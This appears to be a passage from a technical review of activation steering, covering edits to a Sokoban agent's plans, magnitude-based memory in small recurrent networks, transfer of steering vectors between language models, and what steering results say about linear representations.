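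A well-chosen edit can replace thinking steps by supplying part of a plan that the agent would otherwise need more time to compute. Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a corridor that has one box and one target at its far end and another target at its entrance. Pushing a nearby box straight onto the entrance target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. Adding a vector for "step into the corridor" at the entrance, or for "push this box aside" at the nearby box, let the agent solve levels without thinking steps.

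In layer 2, the corridor vector was highly successful, while the box vector did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector did better than the corridor vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two parts of its plan at layer 2 or just after it. If so, an edit that creates a conflict would have to come before that point, while an edit that resolves one directly could come later.

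Further computation can also undo an edit. Taufeeque and colleagues could commit the agent to either of two equally good plans. But when they stopped forcing it to follow a worse plan, it usually formed and followed a better one. They suspect this happened partly because they edited only the current square, so the rest of the state still contained the old plan.

The follow-up paper explains how the state restores itself. The network builds paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, extending them about one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. An edit therefore gains support from neighbouring squares if it joins a box to a target, and loses support if it leads into a wall. When the researchers forced the values at certain wall squares to be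 positive, the erasure stopped and the agent planned a route through the wall.

In the simple memory with 90% retention, every edit fades at the same rate, whatever it represents, whereas in the Sokoban agent, how long an edit lasts depends on whether it fits the level. This mechanism implies that extra thinking steps would strengthen a useful edit and help the network discard a harmful one, though this is a prediction, not a measured result. The mechanism also explains why Bush and colleagues had to repeat the "never" edit at every step to keep the agent off a shorter route.

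On boards much larger than those used in training, the agent's recurrence fails to maintain long paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend paths, the agent solved a level of 40 × 40 squares. This changes the weights, so it isn't steering, but it resembles raising the retention factor in the simple memory so that a value lasts more steps.

### Storage by magnitude instead of direction

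All these edits rely on the network using different directions to represent different things. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that do not do this. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs) trained to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Each had a single state, which contained between 48 and 1,024 numbers. Networks of every size learned to repeat at least 95% of sequences without error.

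The obvious solution is to reserve a separate part of the state for each position in the sequence. But 30 symbols in nine positions would need 270 directions, which is far more than 48 or 64 numbers can keep fully separate. The smallest networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it occurs and record its position by magnitude. A GRU updates its state by

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot u_t,$$

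where $u_t$ contains the new information and the gate $z_t$ determines how much of it enters. In the small networks, all the gates gradually close as the sequence goes on, so each symbol enters at a smaller scale than the one before. After the symbols a, b and c, the state is roughly

$$h=s_1e_a+s_2e_b+s_3e_c,\qquad s_1\gg s_2\gg s_3,$$

where $e_a$ is the direction for a. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The output layer picks out the largest component, a. The network then receives a as its next input and uses it to remove $s_1e_a$ from the state, which leaves b as the largest.

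Suppose the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The state is then $e_a+0.1e_b+0.01e_c$. Changing the second symbol from b to d requires adding exactly $0.1(e_d-e_b)$. At ten times the strength, the same vector would interfere with the first symbol instead. The strength therefore determines which position changes, whereas in ordinary steering it determines how much of a concept appears in the output.

A fixed vector for "d in second place" also fails, because it cannot know which symbol to remove. Adding $0.1e_d$ gives

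$$e_a+0.1e_b+0.1e_d+0.01e_c.$$

After the network produces a, b and d are equally large. Whichever it produces first, the other is still ten times as large as c and will probably come next, so the edit has inserted a symbol instead of replacing one. A mean-difference vector has nearly the same problem, because it subtracts the average of the other symbols rather than the one that is actually there. Projecting out the second position is also impossible, because all positions share the same directions.

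Csordás and colleagues instead learned a vector for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position $j$, and edited the state by

$$h\leftarrow h+s_j\odot(e_{\mathrm{new}}-e_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

They compared this with linear edits, which replace one learned subspace of the state with its value from another sequence. In one version they looked for a subspace for each symbol's position, and in another for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

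| Size of the state | Linear, single symbols | Linear, pairs | By magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear edits fail completely on the two smallest networks, while the edit by magnitude works on all the networks. Its success on the large networks does not show that they also store positions by magnitude, because their gates close in a regular order that learned scales can imitate closely enough. The edit depended on these scales in the networks with 64 numbers, where fixing them at 1 reduced accuracy from 87% to 21%.

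In the same small networks, linear and MLP probes also failed to decode all the symbols of the stored sequence from the state at once. Only probes that removed the symbols one at a time succeeded. A researcher who relied on linear probes might have concluded that the state did not contain the sequence.

It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Larger GRUs used separate subspaces on the same task, which suggests that networks rely on magnitude when they lack room for separate subspaces. Storing items by magnitude also lets a network access them only in a fixed order, whereas a language model may need any earlier word at any time. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers or state-space models, but they argue that large language models may also be short of room because they represent an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream.

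Transformers have less reason to store a sequence by magnitude, because attention can read each earlier token separately. State-space models are more likely to do so, since they must compress the whole text into a fixed-size state, and their retention factors already shrink older inputs. Even so, Paulo and colleagues' state vectors for French and for a gloomy tone worked in RWKV. Those are properties of the whole text, with no position in a sequence. Storage by magnitude would interfere more with changing one remembered item, such as a name or a number from earlier in the prompt.

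## Carrying a steering vector from one model to another

Training gives each network its own coordinates, so a steering vector from one model is usually meaningless in another, even if both have the same width. SAE features from SDXL Turbo worked in SDXL without conversion, but Turbo is derived from SDXL. For models trained separately, researchers fit a mapping from one model's activations to the other's and use it to convert the vector. Within a family of language models, a converted vector can steer almost as well as one computed in the target model itself. The evidence for transfer between families is weaker. Conversion often fails for concepts that are rare in the text used to fit the mapping.

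### Fitting the mapping and converting the vector

The experimenter runs the same texts through the source model, which supplies the vector, and the target model, which the vector will steer. A chosen layer in each model gives pairs of activations $(h_S, h_T)$. The mapping consists of the matrix $A$ and offset $p$ that best predict one from the other:

$$\min_{A,\,p}\ \mathbb E\,\big\|A h_S+p-h_T\big\|^2.$$

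A mapping with an offset is called affine. The matrix need not be square, so the models can have different widths.

The offset disappears when the mapping acts on a difference between two activations:

$$(A h^{+}+p)-(A h^{-}+p)=A\,(h^{+}-h^{-}).$$

A mean-difference vector $v$ is an average of differences between activations, so the offset cancels and the converted vector is $Av$. The experimenter then adds $Av$ to the target model's activations at some strength, as in ordinary activation addition.

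Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, nevertheless convert vectors with $Av+p$. Their hypothesis is that an affine mapping connects models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, because the models build their activations from the same features. If $c(x)$ lists how active each feature is on text $x$, then

$$h_S=W_S^\top c(x)+b_S,\qquad h_T=W_T^\top c(x)+b_T.$$

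In this account the offset is $p=b_T-Ab_S$, which contains only constants. It reflects where each model's activations are centred and does not depend on the concept.

The offset's effect depends on its length. If $Av=(2,0)$, an offset of (0, 0.2) turns the vector by 6 degrees, but an offset of (0, 2) turns it by 45. Adding the same offset to every converted vector also makes vectors for unrelated concepts more alike. Swapping the positive and negative examples should reverse a steering vector, but the reversed vector converts to $-Av+p$, which is not the opposite of $Av+p$. Bello and colleagues do not compare steering with and without the offset. Their converted vectors mostly behaved like native ones, so the offset was probably small or harmless in their models.

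### From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B

Bello and colleagues fitted their mapping on ten million tokens of general text, using layer 20 of both models. They computed vectors on the 2B model for 13 sets of two-choice questions and used the converted vectors to steer the 9B model. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other, and compared the results with those from native vectors. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.73, for a preference for immediate rewards, to 0.98, for the belief that humans are not watching.

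These correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. They are computed across questions at a fixed steering strength, and the model's answers would vary from question to question even without steering. If neither vector had any effect, both sets of measurements would describe the unsteered model and the correlation would be exactly 1. A test on written answers is more informative. In that test, a converted vector changed the model's refusal rate about as much as a native one did, although with only 15 samples at each strength.

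Bello and colleagues also looked for a linear relation between two SAE dictionaries, one trained on each model, with 16,384 directions each. A linear mapping from the 9B dictionary to the 2B dictionary left an error with a norm of about 114, which they consider small because random matrices left much more. But if every direction has length 1, as SAE training commonly ensures, the whole 2B dictionary has a norm of only $\sqrt{16384}=128$. Because the 9B directions have 3,584 entries each, a linear mapping could fit 22% of the squared norm of an unrelated dictionary, leaving an error of about 113. The measured error is therefore roughly what chance would produce, probably because the features are in different orders in separately trained SAEs.

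Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding steering test on the same two models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Model stitching means running the early layers of one model, converting the activations, and finishing the computation in the other model. They fitted mappings in both directions together on web text, penalizing any change in an activation after it was converted to the other model's format and back. They connected layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 33 of the 9B model because this pair of layers had the most closely correlated activations.

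Stitching upwards predicted text worse than the 2B model alone. The 9B model's prediction loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28 when it worked from the 2B model's converted activations, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model by itself. Single directions transferred better. Chen and colleagues computed a vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on its translation. They converted each vector with the matrix alone, then held the activations' component along the converted vector at its usual value for that language. The models answered 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the target language.

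| Answers in the desired language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

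Conversion preserved nearly all of the effect for German and Spanish and almost none for Czech. The average for the 9B model understates the loss, because its native vectors failed in nine languages, including French, Italian and Dutch. In the other eleven languages, native vectors averaged 54% and converted ones 18%. Native vectors for the same nine languages worked in the 2B model, and the nine are consecutive when sorted alphabetically by language code, from French to Romanian, so the cause may be a technical fault.

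Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. This is expected, because they fitted the mapping to minimise the average error over the training text. In text that is nearly all English, activations hardly vary along a direction that separates Latvian from English, so the mapping can lose that direction and still reproduce most activations well.

Vectors for other instructions, such as the format of an answer, transferred less well. They sometimes matched native vectors but never beat them, and they were generally weak when moved from the small model to the large one. Chen and colleagues suspect the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The vectors came from the end of a chat prompt, but the web text used for the mapping contained no such tokens.

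### Why a direction can survive when a dictionary does not

The same mappings can convert a whole SAE. The procedure maps an activation in the larger model down to the smaller one, applies the smaller model's SAE, and maps the result back up. If $P_\downarrow$ and $P_\uparrow$ are the two matrices, this is equivalent to a new SAE with encoder $P_\downarrow W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}P_\uparrow$, plus adjusted constants. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in activations each SAE left unexplained.

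| Models | Original SAE, smaller model | Converted SAE, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% |

An SAE's dictionary has to reproduce the whole activation. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so an SAE converted from the smaller model to the larger can't reproduce at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions. A steering vector doesn't have this problem, because it only has to change part of the activation and the target model supplies the rest.

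Steering can also work with a converted vector that reconstructs the native one poorly. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the converted vector explains at most 25% of the native vector's squared length. Doubling its strength still adds the full intended amount along the native direction, but also adds an unwanted perpendicular component about 1.7 times as large. This component may do little harm if later layers are insensitive to it. Text and image vectors for the same emotion steered vision-language models in similar ways, despite even lower cosine similarities.

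An average over the dictionary also hides large differences between features. Chen and colleagues divided GPT-2's features into structural ones, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic ones, such as a feature for food. Structural features stay active when the subject of a sentence changes. They transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Someone who needs only one vector can choose a feature that transfers well, even though others in the dictionary do not.

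A feature can keep its function after transfer and still have side effects. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head. After conversion to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off a head, but it also switched on another.

Further training repaired the converted dictionaries. Chen and colleagues needed 30% to 50% less computation to train a good SAE on Pythia-160M when they started from a converted dictionary instead of random weights. That figure includes the computation used for the mapping.

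Probes are another kind of direction that can transfer, but they use the mapping in reverse. A probe gives an activation the score $w\cdot h$. To use a small model's probe on a large model, one maps the large model's activation down with a matrix $D$ and offset $d$:

$$w\cdot(Dh+d)=(D^\top w)\cdot h+w\cdot d.$$

The offset matters here only because it shifts the threshold between the two classes. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features did worse, especially at recognising programming code and languages. Retraining them on the same features nearly closed the gap, so the converted features still contained the information the probes needed.

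### Mappings fitted on token embeddings

Models that share a tokenizer already contain matching vectors, because each model has an output embedding $u_i$ for every token $i$. The inner product of $u_i$ with the final activation gives the score for token $i$ as the next token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear mapping between the output embeddings of two models, using 100,000 tokens and no text. They then used this mapping to convert steering vectors from the middle layers.

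It isn't obvious that this should work, since the mapping is built without any middle-layer activations. Lee and colleagues explain it through the residual stream. Adding $u_i$ to the final activation makes token $i$ more likely, and a vector added earlier remains in the stream while later blocks add to it. A steering vector that works mainly by promoting certain words should therefore transfer along with the embeddings of those words. In Llama 3, for example, the vector for preferring immediate rewards lies close to words such as "simpler". After the vector was converted from the 8B model to the 3B model, its closest words included "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

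Lee and colleagues converted vectors from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models and tested them in the 8B model, on the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had used for Llama 2. In most cases, the probability of the target behaviour changed with steering strength in much the same way as with a native vector, meaning one computed from the 8B model itself. In transfers among four sizes of GPT-2, subtracting a converted toxicity vector usually reduced toxic continuations about as much as subtracting a native one. However, Lee and colleagues did not compare the converted vectors with random ones, which matters because it is fairly easy to reduce toxicity by accident.

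The method depends on how well the models' embeddings match. Most tokens had similar positions relative to one another across the GPT-2 models and across the output embeddings of the Llama 3 models. Steering vectors can still transfer between models whose embeddings match poorly. The Gemma 2 embeddings did, yet mappings fitted on those models' activations can transfer some language vectors almost intact.

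Researchers had used embeddings in this way before. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, steered with a trained matrix $W$ instead of a vector. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each output embedding $e$ with $e+\epsilon We$. With $c$ for the final activation, a token's score becomes

$$c\cdot(e+\epsilon We)=(c+\epsilon W^\top c)\cdot e,$$

so the effect is the same as adding a vector to the final activation, except that the vector depends on the activation. If a matrix $H$ maps the target model's embeddings to the source's, the converted steer is $H^\top WH$.

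Han and colleagues trained a steer on GPT-2 large to reduce toxic text, then converted it for other models. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and averaged the toxicity of the most toxic one across prompts. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this score was 0.527 without steering, 0.307 with the converted steer and 0.296 with a steer trained on that model, so conversion kept about 95% of the reduction. The gap was larger in GPT-2 medium, where the score was 0.308 with the converted steer and 0.215 with the native one.

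### Transfer between model families

Models from different families usually split text into different tokens, so their activations do not pair up token by token. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by taking each feature's highest value over a whole passage. It uses 500,000 passages to fit mappings between a labelled SAE for Gemma-2-2B and models from the GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama families. An experimenter can then pick a concept from the SAE's labels, such as chess, and convert it into a steering vector for a model that has no SAE.

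Puri and colleagues compared five kinds of mapping, and orthogonal Procrustes worked best for steering. This method allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. Ordinary regression fits the data more closely, but it shrinks whatever it predicts poorly, which can distort the angles between concepts. Procrustes may also be less likely to fit noise because it is more restricted.

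Stricter tests have given less encouraging results. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, which made them put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a mean-difference vector between the fine-tuned and original versions. Subtracting this vector reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random vectors of the same length changed the number by no more than two.

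Syed then converted the vectors with a regularised linear mapping and tested all 12 combinations of source and target. Six of them reduced the number of affected answers by between 13 and 46. But in all six, a random vector of the same length produced a reduction at least half as large.

Random vectors as long as the one converted from Gemma had a large effect on Qwen, while random vectors as long as Qwen's native vector had almost none. The converted vector was therefore probably long enough to disrupt Qwen regardless of its direction. The pattern across source models also fits this explanation.

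| Source model | Standardised size of its own change | Other models affected | Reduction in affected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 614 | 3 of 3 | 43, 23 and 20 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96 | 2 of 3 | 46 and 25 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 24 | 1 of 3 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 0 of 3 | none |

Syed describes Gemma and Qwen as good donors of the misalignment direction. The ranking of donors exactly matches the ranking of source models by the standardised size of their change, so Gemma's and Qwen's vectors may just have been longer. However, standardised size is not the same as length, and four models are too few to tell.

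Despite these failures, most of the converted directions contained information. Used as probes, they separated fine-tuned from original activations with 72% to 93% accuracy. The direction from Ministral reached 90% in Gemma but had no effect when Syed steered with it.

### Nonlinear mappings

Some researchers suspect that a linear mapping is too simple to connect different model families. Syed cites Jiralerspong and Bricken, who transferred a sycophancy vector between Llama and Qwen using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models together. They did not test random vectors. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine mappings.

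With a nonlinear mapping $T$, there is no single converted vector, because the change

$$T(h+v)-T(h)$$

depends on the activation $h$. The experimenter instead has to convert the target's current activation into the source model's space, add the vector there, convert the result back, and apply the change.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Their mapping, MATCHA, builds each layer of one model by passing a weighted mixture of all the other model's layers through a small nonlinear network. They tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

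One test applied a probe for false answers to activations converted from another model. The scores below are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Mapping | Models of similar size | Small model's probe, large model's activations | Large model's probe, small model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer to one layer | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Nonlinear, layers matched by depth | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
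| Nonlinear, learned mixture of layers | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

MATCHA also transferred a refusal vector better than the other mappings on three sets of prompts. Its advantage in reconstructing activations was largest when the two models came from different families, though pairs that included Gemma did worse than the rest.

The comparison doesn't establish that the mapping has to be nonlinear. Sudakov and colleagues fitted everything on about 1,000 conversations, using only the last token of each prompt. The activations have well over 1,000 entries, so a separate linear regression for each pair of layers has fewer examples than it needs. The nonlinear mappings share one network across all layers, so every prompt gives them many examples. The comparison would be fairer if the linear mapping were shared in the same way or fitted on millions of tokens.

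### Other architectures and modalities

All of these experiments carry vectors from one text transformer to another. The procedure requires only paired activations, so one could also fit a mapping between a transformer and the residual stream of a state-space model. Mamba and BTLM, which Paulo and colleagues steered separately, would be a natural pair because they were trained on the same text. Converting a vector for Mamba's recurrent state would be harder, since the effect of an edit there also depends on how much of the state the model keeps at each step.

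Captioned pictures could supply the pairs for learning a mapping between an image model and a language model. The projection layer of a vision-language model is already such a mapping, although developers train it to produce good answers rather than to match activations. Steering image tokens with text vectors inside a vision-language model depends on what that layer has learned.

### Controls and the cost of conversion

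A mapping should come from text unrelated to the steering vector, because otherwise it can succeed by construction. Suppose an experimenter fits it on the same positive and negative examples that produced the vector. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear mapping can usually fit them all exactly, even if the two models have nothing in common. Averaging each group and subtracting then gives

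$$A v_S=\bar h_T^{+}-\bar h_T^{-}=v_T.$$

In this case, the converted vector is the same as the target model's native vector, so its success doesn't show whether the models share structure. Bello and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Puri and colleagues fitted their mappings on general text. Syed used the same 115 prompts for the vectors and the mappings. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues also used a single dataset for both.

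The best random control is a random vector from the source model, passed through the same mapping and scaled to the same length as the converted vector. A random vector drawn directly in the target model is a weaker control because most of its length may lie in directions in which the target's activations vary little, whereas a fitted mapping mainly produces directions in which they vary more.

The need for a random-vector control depends on the behaviour. Syed counted how often a model stopped inserting code, which any strong enough disturbance might cause. Chen and colleagues did not steer with random vectors either, but a random vector is very unlikely to make a model answer in fluent German. Their positive results for common languages are therefore the most convincing evidence of transfer.

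Converting a single mean-difference vector rarely takes less work than computing one directly in the target model. Bello and colleagues computed their refusal vector from 256 prompts, but training the mapping took ten million tokens and about 200 minutes. If each prompt had 40 tokens, that much text would be enough to compute about 1,000 native vectors. Chen and colleagues had to run text in each language through the target model to set the steering strength. With the matching English text, they could have used those runs to compute a native vector.

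A mapping makes more sense when the direction was hard to find. Training and labelling an SAE takes far more work than fitting a mapping, and Puri and colleagues estimate that reusing an SAE reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of 10 to 100. Embedding mappings need even less compute because neither model has to process any text, but the two models must share a tokenizer and have matching embeddings.

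## What steering results show about linear representation

The linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode many concepts as directions in activation space, is the usual explanation for why steering works. Researchers often treat a working vector as evidence for the hypothesis, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the hypothesis has several versions, steering tests only one of them, and both successes and failures have other possible explanations.

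### Three versions of the hypothesis

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three versions of the claim that a concept, such as male versus female, is represented linearly. In the subspace version, the difference between paired words, such as "king" and "queen", points in the same direction for every pair. In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept from the activations. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

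They prove how the versions are related at the last step of a language model, where the final activation $\lambda$ meets the output embedding $\gamma_y$ of each possible next word $y$:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto e^{\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_y}.$$

Suppose the subspace version holds, so that the embeddings in every pair differ by a positive multiple of one direction $g_W$. The log-odds within a pair are then

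$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=\lambda\cdot(\gamma_{\text{queen}}-\gamma_{\text{king}})=a\,\lambda\cdot g_W,\qquad a>0,$$

so the same direction works as a probe. A clean steering vector $v_W$ must meet a further condition, because it has to leave alone every concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$:

$$v_W\cdot g_W>0,\qquad v_W\cdot g_Z=0.$$

Suppose the probe direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for capital letters is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both readings by 1, so it also makes capitals more likely. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender reading by 1 and leaves the capitals reading unchanged. The ideal probe and the ideal steering vector for gender are therefore 45 degrees apart, even though all three versions hold.

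Park and colleagues reconcile the two vectors by replacing the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", under which independent concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance of all word embeddings, which gives $v_W=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}g_W$. In LLaMA-2, paired words shared a direction for 26 of the 27 concepts tested, all except the relation between a thing and its part. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector at a strength of 0.2 moved "queen" from the fourth most likely next word to the first.

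The proof covers only the final layer, whereas most steering takes place in the middle of the network. The evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular is also weak. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. A follow-up by Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

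Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object. When the coordinates change to $h'=Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns a steering vector of (1, 1) into (2, 1) and a probe of (1, 1) into (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.8, although only the coordinates have changed.

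This is a practical problem inside attention layers, where different weights can produce different queries and keys but the same outputs. Cosine similarities between keys can therefore change with the weights even when the network computes the same function. Such comparisons may still be meaningful in the residual stream, but adding a probe's weights as a steering vector still assumes that the ordinary dot product is the right inner product.

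### Reading a concept and changing it

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the confusion about linear representation to conflating whether the activations contain a concept in linear form with whether the rest of the network uses it. A probe can test only the first. Lee and colleagues also want every claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset. Without these details, the claim that some concepts are linear is almost impossible to refute, while a single counterexample refutes the claim that all of them are.

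*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) adds an intermediate test for robot controllers. A probe must stay accurate, without retraining, when the researcher changes the parts of the input that the probed quantity depends on. This catches probes that rely on something merely correlated with that quantity, but passing the test does not show that the controller uses the information.

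A direction that accurately separates examples of a concept may not work well for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The difference-in-means direction separated the cases best, but steering with it had little effect and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, did control the model.

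*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between steering quality and the distance between positive and negative activations. Braun and colleagues had found that steering was more reliable when the two groups separated cleanly. These results are compatible, because groups that are far apart can still overlap if the activations within each group vary a lot.

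Steering can also work when the model's own output layer cannot read the correct answer from unsteered activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, on six language models. For each task, the steering vector was the mean difference in activations between prompts with worked examples and prompts without them. The paper also applied each model's output layer to unsteered activations at earlier depths to see whether it could read the answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the output layer could not read the answer at any depth. A small nonlinear probe could read it in five of those ten. The answer was readable but steering failed in only three combinations.

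The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. The vector probably specifies the task, and later layers work out the answer, which would explain the gap. A probe for the task might therefore have succeeded even though the search for the answer failed.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) seems to contradict Nadaf. In 25 controlled sets of concepts, a measure of how accessible a concept is to the model's output layer predicted the effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. The results may differ because a vector that directly promotes certain words should line up with the output layer, while one that starts a longer computation need not.

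Adding a direction and removing it can also give different answers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably changes the language a model writes in, but removing it does not completely erase the language's identity, so the direction is not the model's only representation of the language. In a study of medical errors, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing the relevant direction lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using it, but adding a fixed vector along that direction did not correct the errors.

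### What a working vector shows

For a small edit, the change in a network's output is approximately

$$\Delta o\approx\alpha Jv,$$

where $J$ describes how strongly the output responds to each direction at the edited layer. A steering experiment measures $Jv$ and not $v$ itself. If $Jv_0=0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then $v+v_0$ has the same effect as $v$, and so does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$. A successful vector therefore shows that later layers respond to it. It does not identify the direction in which the network normally stores the concept.

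*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument and tests it on five traits, including formality and sentiment, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Mean-difference vectors and vectors from principal component analysis had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, but their effects always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

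The mathematical point is sound, but these tests support it only weakly. A random vector of length 1 is a tiny addition if the steering vector is much longer. Two vectors can also have equal effects because neither does much. The pair with a cosine similarity of −0.54 was meant to change sentiment in Llama. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the second vector may have pointed in the opposite direction to the one intended. In that case, strong steering should have produced opposite results.

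Goldman-Wetzler and Turner provide better evidence. Nadaf reports that they found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all produce the same behaviour. A single direction that all the vectors partly share cannot easily explain this. If 800 vectors of length 1 are exactly perpendicular, they can have a common component of at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035, along any one direction. To have the same component along that direction as a vector pointing straight along it, each would have to be about 28 times as long. More likely, later layers convert many different inputs into the same behaviour. The image generator whose lettering improved about equally with two quite different sets of vectors is a similar case.

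A random-vector control can show that the direction matters, but not that it represents the intended concept. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, found little or no effect in five of six models when both directions defining the plane were random. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so almost any vector computed from real activations could have a larger effect, including one for the wrong concept. A stricter control would use a mean-difference vector from shuffled labels or a vector for a related concept.

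A vector can have a specific and useful effect without containing what appears in the output. Meral and colleagues' constant vectors improved the lettering on signs, but the words came from the frozen network. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* also reports a much smaller set of vectors, fitted only to the text stream, the prompted pass and the early steps. This set contains about 35,000 numbers and still recovered 89.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Similarly, passing Nadaf's vectors through the output layer gives incoherent lists of words, even for tasks where steering is over 90% accurate.

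Showing that a network stores a concept along a direction requires evidence from the unsteered network as well as steering results. The unsteered network's activations should vary along the direction when the concept varies, and blocking that variation should change its behaviour. The Sokoban agent nearly meets this standard because the directions that predict its normal moves can also be used to redirect it.

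### What a failed vector shows

A failed steering vector is even harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have estimated the direction badly, added it in the wrong place or chosen a poor strength. Failures are most informative when another edit succeeded on the same network.

| Edit that did poorly | Edit that worked | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference for legible text in an image generator | Constant vectors fitted to the output | Poor estimate |
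| Mean difference at a fork in a gridworld | Constant vector from policy gradients | No difference at the moment of choice |
| Class direction at a U-Net's bottleneck | The same method in a neighbouring block | Small map, or skip connections that bypass the edit |
| Replacing a linear subspace in a small recurrent network | Edit scaled by position in the sequence | Storage by magnitude |

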